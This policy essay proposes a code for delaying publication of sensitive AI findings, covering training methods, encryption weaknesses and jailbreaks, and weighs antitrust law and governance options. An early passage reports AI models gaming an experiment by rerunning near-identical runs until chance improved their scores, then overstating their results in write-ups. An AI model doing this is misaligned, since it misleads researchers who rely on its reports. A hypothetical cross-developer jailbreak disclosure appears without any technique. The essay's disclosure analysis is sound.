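*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested rediscovery more directly. Two AI models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the models had never seen.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the method, called SDPO. Usually, a model being trained to program receives only a pass or fail result for each answer. SDPO adds feedback, such as an error message. The same model then reassesses its original answer, token by token, with the feedback included in its input, and training moves it towards these better-informed assessments. On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for a strong existing method.

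Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and their write-ups overstated how successful and original the results were.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of newer models, but they still did not fully match it. This suggests that a rival who hears the general idea of a training method may need to do a lot more work to use it.

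This is some evidence against quick rediscovery, but it comes from two models working alone on one problem. People rediscovered the method almost at once. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from a team at UCLA, the University of Hong Kong and Meta, presented a very similar method in the same month. Its model reassesses its answer after seeing a correct solution, while SDPO can also use an error message. Both teams built on the same earlier research. Hübotter and colleagues, who had started their project in the summer of 2025, cite the other paper as concurrent work. If they had kept their result secret in January 2026, the central idea would have come out anyway.

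Cryptography may be easier for AI models than inventing training methods, because a computer can often check a mathematical result quickly, while a training experiment is slow and noisy. Anthropic and OpenAI date their discoveries only to "recent months", which is too vague to calculate a rate of discovery. A finding that several leading laboratories could reach with shared methods could be kept back for perhaps a few months, which seems a reasonable guess. One that depends on an unusual idea could be kept back much longer.

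### When is the delay worth having?

Restraint only delays the spread of a finding, so its value depends mostly on what defenders can do in the meantime. Suppose that repairing a weakness takes six months. If the finder publishes immediately, attackers can use the weakness for all six. If the finder stays silent and a hostile group rediscovers it after three months on average, attackers can use it for about 3.4 months of the six. Silence can therefore be worthwhile even though the secret has only a 14% chance of lasting until the repair is complete, because it still cuts the expected exposure by more than 40%.

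The result changes if silence slows the repair. Suppose the repair takes nine months because many people who need to act don't know there is a problem. Attackers can then use the weakness for about 6.1 months, slightly longer than if the finder had published at once. In this example, silence delays attackers by at most three months on average, so it isn't worthwhile if it slows the repair by more than that. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of silence, because publication helps many attackers, while rediscovery may help only one.

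The cryptography case shows how to delay publication without slowing defenders much. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2 American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but did not say what the discoveries were. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption and to remove several methods it had not approved. Operators can do this without knowing what the weaknesses are. Anthropic and OpenAI had not planned to finish moving their own systems for several years. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already uses one of the new standards, according to Martin.

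Delaying publication may give less protection to messages that an attacker has already recorded. Officials worry that some encrypted data collected today could still be damaging if someone decrypts it a decade from now. If the withheld weaknesses make it possible to decrypt recorded messages, new encryption will protect only new ones. The method would have to stay secret for as long as the recorded messages remain sensitive, and few of the figures above make that look likely.

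With ordinary software, a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study of Firefox security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. In the study, GLM-5.3 used the fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Secrecy about such a flaw is most useful if it lasts until users have installed the update, which is hard for a project that develops its code in public.

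Some findings are better published straight away. One of Anthropic's lattice papers described a quantum attack on the new standards, but the panel that reviewed it estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, which no computer could ever perform. The other three papers supported the security of lattice encryption. Withholding the papers would have protected nobody and would have kept cryptographers from checking standards meant to last for decades. The panel warned that researchers would probably make the attack more efficient, which is a reason for defenders to learn about it early, while attackers still can't use it.

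Keeping a training method like SDPO secret would mainly hurt researchers. Other groups would spend months and a lot of computing time repeating the work, and the first team would lose the credit as soon as one of them published. Unless the method was clearly dangerous and no other group was close to finding it, the team would give up a great deal for a delay of perhaps a few weeks.

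## What would a restraint code for AI findings contain?

A code for AI findings would have to work quickly, because most of the findings it covered would stay secret for only months. Its adviser would also have to tell AI companies when safety doesn't justify withholding a result, since they often prefer to keep results to themselves. The secretary of Britain's DSMA Committee seldom has to do this, because newspapers want to publish and only need advice on what to leave out.

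The code could keep the basic promise of the British system. Developers, outside evaluators, universities and journals would agree to ask for advice on certain kinds of finding, but could reject it.

### The main features

Members and officials would agree on the categories and publish them, since Australia's editors lost track of notices that the government kept secret. The categories might include help with biological weapons, attacks on widely used software or encryption, ways to bypass several models' safeguards, and methods that make models much more capable. Each would need a few worked examples, because British officials and editors read the same notice differently and discovered this only through the cable-vetting story. Either side could veto a permanent change. But the British committee took nearly four years to add counter-terrorism policing, so the code should allow provisional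 categories that lapse after six months unless both sides adopt them.

A secretariat of about ten people would give the advice, and would need to include biologists, cryptographers and people who have trained large models. Britain's secretary has had to look elsewhere for someone who could judge a book about submarines. The secretariat would aim to answer within five working days, and would usually advise publication. It would also check whether redactions work. The Partnership on AI describes a case in which an organisation publishes the parts of its research it considers safe, and a student uses them to reconstruct the rest. The secretariat could test for this by giving a strong AI model the redacted paper and asking it to fill the gaps.

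What a member told the secretariat would be confidential, and the government could not use it to seek an injunction, a use the *Guardian* had feared. The secretariat couldn't guarantee this alone. In the Afghan case, ministers went to court even though the journalists had cooperated. Government departments would therefore have to sign the promise too, though a law would be safer.

Every request to withhold a finding would come with written reasons, unlike the secrecy order that George Davida received in 1978. The secretariat would also state in writing when it disagreed with a company that wanted to withhold a finding. The company could still keep the finding as a trade secret, but it could not claim the code's support. This would make it harder to use the pretext that Crootof warned about.

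Anyone with a direct interest could appeal to a panel of developers, outside researchers and a member of the public. Anthony Barber's 1967 objection to non-binding rulings matters less here, because the panel would rule only on the secretariat's advice. For example, an evaluator could appeal when a company wanted to cut an awkward passage from a report. If the evaluator won, the company could no longer cite the code to justify the cut.

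Restrictions would end after 90 days unless the secretariat set another date and explained why. Davida's order had no end date. A restriction could also end early if another group was about to publish the same finding, an arrangement the Partnership on AI calls "evented release".

A public log would list each restriction's category, duration and renewals. Readers would then know more about what was being withheld than Israelis know about what their newspapers leave out. Entries that would give away sensitive information would appear later but still count in the yearly total.

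Finally, researchers would get credit for withheld work, which would deal with the part of Szilard's problem that extra pay could not. Herbert Anderson held back his doctoral thesis in 1940 with only a hope of publishing it later. Under the code, the secretariat would keep a sealed, dated copy of each withheld paper. An expert who had read the paper could also give a future employer a reference that described its quality without revealing the method.

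### Three invented findings

The periods below are starting points for negotiation, and nobody has tested them.

| | Biology test | Shared jailbreak | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | Secretariat, government AI institute, companies that make DNA to order | Secretariat, every affected developer, companies that host the models | Secretariat, government AI institute |
| What the public learns | The result and how the testers got it, before the model's release | A general description and the results of a retest, after 60 days | The size of the improvement, after 30 days |
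| What stays private | Tasks, transcripts and where the model helped most | Prompts, templates and harmful answers | The method |
| For how long | Yearly review | Until it stops working, with a yearly review | 90 days, renewable once |

In the first case, a developer gives 100 people with no training in biology harmless planning tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Half use an unreleased model and half use only a search engine. The group with the model completes 45% of the tasks, and the group with the search engine completes 20%.

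The Frontier Model Forum's guidance might let the developer publish little more than an overall risk level. The secretariat would ask the developer to publish both percentages, the participants' backgrounds and whether the model's safeguards were on. None of this would help anyone make a weapon, and Anthropic has already said publicly that one of its models could help people with basic training. But the list of tasks on which the model helped most would stay private, because it could show an attacker where to use the model. The government institute would get everything and could repeat the test. DNA companies would get enough to check whether their order screening was still adequate.

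If the developer decided not to release the model, it would still publish the result within six months, because competitors might be close to building something similar. An early warning is also useful when nobody can take the technology back. O'Brien and colleagues consider a hypothetical change that makes an open-source biological design tool better at designing pathogens. Reporting the change would let governments follow progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

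In the second case, a graduate student finds a jailbreak that works on models from four developers, one of which releases open weights. She sends one report to the secretariat, which forwards it to all four developers the same day. The secretariat also tells other companies that host the open-weight model.

If the secretariat retested the models after 60 days and found that three of the four developers had blocked the jailbreak, naming those three would identify the fourth to anyone who knew which models the student had tested. The fourth developer would therefore get one extension of 30 days, after which the secretariat would publish all four names. Publishing the names might attract some attackers to the weak model, but a general description of the jailbreak would help them little, and customers need to know that the developer had three months to act. The student would get public credit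 when the description appeared. Only vetted researchers could see her prompts while the prompts still worked on copies of the open-weight model.

If somebody else posted the jailbreak on X after ten days, waiting to describe it would be pointless. The developers could warn their customers immediately, and the secretariat would ask members only to withhold the exact prompt.

In the third and hardest case, a company finds a training method that reaches the same ability with a fifth of the computing power. There is nothing to patch, but regulators would need to know about it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2024 that governments were using computing power to decide which models to regulate. If a rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer using the new method could match a model at that threshold with 2 × 10^25 operations and escape the rule.

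The secretariat would not tell other developers about the method, since that would spread it. Publishing the size of the improvement after 30 days would alert them that there was something to find. That is a real drawback, but regulators could hardly change a threshold in public without explaining why. The method could stay private for 90 days, or 180 with a renewal, while the government institute tested models trained with it. A longer restriction would probably achieve little, because another laboratory might well have found the method by then.

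After that, a university team would publish its paper with the original date. A company might keep the method for commercial reasons, but the log would record that the safety restriction had ended. Most training methods would never reach this stage, because the secretariat would see no particular danger in them.

### Hidden results and missing details

No voluntary code can stop a developer from withholding a bad result from the secretariat, or from avoiding the test that might produce one. But outside evaluators could join the code in their own right, so that a company would not be the only possible source of bad news about its models. Employees also need somewhere safe to report concealment. Beyond that, the code would have to rely on laws that require companies to publish their risk assessments.

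Safety researchers worry that a code would keep them from details they need. Independent checking is already rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but more secrecy is unlikely to make such checks more common.

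Vetted researchers should therefore be able to get withheld details within about two weeks. The Partnership on AI warns that vetting takes resources and can lead to accusations of gatekeeping, because anyone can claim to be working on a defence. Applicants the secretariat turns down should be able to appeal. Journals and conferences would also have to change their rules, since some might reject a paper whose authors withheld some of their data. Journals and conferences that joined the code could let a reviewer inspect the data privately.

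### Would the code break antitrust law?

Competitors who agree to hold something back may break the law even if they mean well. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to limit output, as illegal in themselves. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that public safety arguments do poorly even under that test. The people who wrote it helped develop a bill to change this.

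On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating. If a court accepts that argument, it will be risky for a company even to ask in public whether a restraint code is legal.

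The AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, but they have little sympathy in Washington. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also questioned the sincerity of companies that seek more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

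A publication code would be much narrower than a slowdown, because its members would make no agreement about what to build or when to sell it. Passing on a jailbreak is much like sharing information about a cyber threat. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing cyber threat information, and Congress protected the practice by statute in 2015. An agreement to withhold training methods carries more antitrust risk, since it could keep smaller competitors behind. The secretariat should deal with each company separately on these methods and never tell one what another has submitted. Even then, a court might see the secretariat as a go-between for competitors.

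The companies may be more cautious than they need to be. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing procedures give them more room to coordinate than one would think from the argument over a waiver. For example, they can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its view of a proposed arrangement. ProMarket notes that a favourable letter makes later enforcement much less likely but does not rule it out. Just Security objects that such letters often take months. That would be too slow for an urgent finding, but the companies could get one letter for a standing code before it took effect.

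A letter from the department would not stop private lawsuits like the one the consumers filed, so members would be safer with a statute. In July 2026, a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information, or jointly delay developing or releasing AI, to address listed risks such as biological and cyber weapons. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks.

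A company could find it hard to prove "exclusively" when the secret is also worth money. The secretariat's written reasons would help, because they would predate the lawsuit and come from someone with no stake in the company. The bill should also explicitly cover delays in publishing research, since Just Security describes only delays in developing or releasing AI.

### Laboratories outside the code

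A laboratory that hadn't joined could publish whatever the members withheld. The Partnership on AI adds that a competitor might use the delay to launch a similar system before anyone had found a way to limit the harm. Short restrictions would reduce the disadvantage to members, and the public-domain exception would let them publish once the finding was public.

Members also need some assurance that the others are keeping to the agreement, which Joliot never had in 1939. Anthropic has similarly said it expects it would slow or pause its most advanced work if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. The log would provide some of this assurance, though it would not include findings that members never reported.

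Outsiders could use the code without joining it. The *New York Times* received the British secretary's advice through the *Guardian*, and a Chinese developer should likewise hear about a jailbreak that affects its model. But few governments would share a method of breaking encryption with a rival. The code would be weakest for findings like that, which other states have the most reason to look for on their own.

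### Who could run it?

Government AI institutes, such as Britain's, have the technical staff and can handle classified information. But they answer to governments that may want to exploit a flaw or punish the company that reports it, so they would be better suited to advising on the code than to hosting it.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have much of the trust in one another that a restraint code would need. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to train competing models on their models' answers. Antitrust concerns limited even this work. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious about discussing how to detect the copying and had not discussed how to counter it. The Forum includes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but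 not SpaceXAI or any start-up. Under a restraint code, members would also be judging results that might embarrass them.

Journals and preprint servers could require authors to seek advice, but they often see a paper only after colleagues have read it, and companies publish many of their reports on their own websites. An international body would have the best claim to advise laboratories everywhere, but governments would probably take years to agree on its powers.

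An independent nonprofit seems the best choice, with a joint committee modelled on Britain's and seats for outside researchers and the public. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute could host it, since its CERT Coordination Center has decades of experience with software flaws. O'Brien and colleagues also suggested the institute as one of several bodies that could develop a common language for reporting dangerous capabilities. Foreign developers might distrust an American host, so the nonprofit would need partners abroad. Companies and governments should both fund it, so that neither could close it alone.

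A smaller version could start sooner. The Partnership on AI has proposed a pool of experts, bound by non-disclosure agreements, who would advise researchers on difficult publication decisions.

### What the Paris Call promises

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, and its text gives some idea of what they would accept in a restraint code (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signers agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, but they did not define "non-sensitive" or say who would decide. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

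They were much vaguer about working together. They recognised the value of warning one another about serious incidents, but their only mention of a permanent arrangement was "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". None of them promised to seek advice before publishing or to withhold anything.

*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) contains the first list of signers, which had six states and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Dutch government's list of November 10 added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), although the US treasury secretary joined the discussions. SpaceXAI was on neither list, so only two of the four companies in the antitrust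 lawsuit had signed.

The French safety group CeSIA correctly complained that the declaration has no penalties, but Britain's code has none either. The absence of Google and Meta matters more, because a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may well work on theirs too.

The signers could begin by defining "non-sensitive" for biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google and Meta, has already sorted much of that material.
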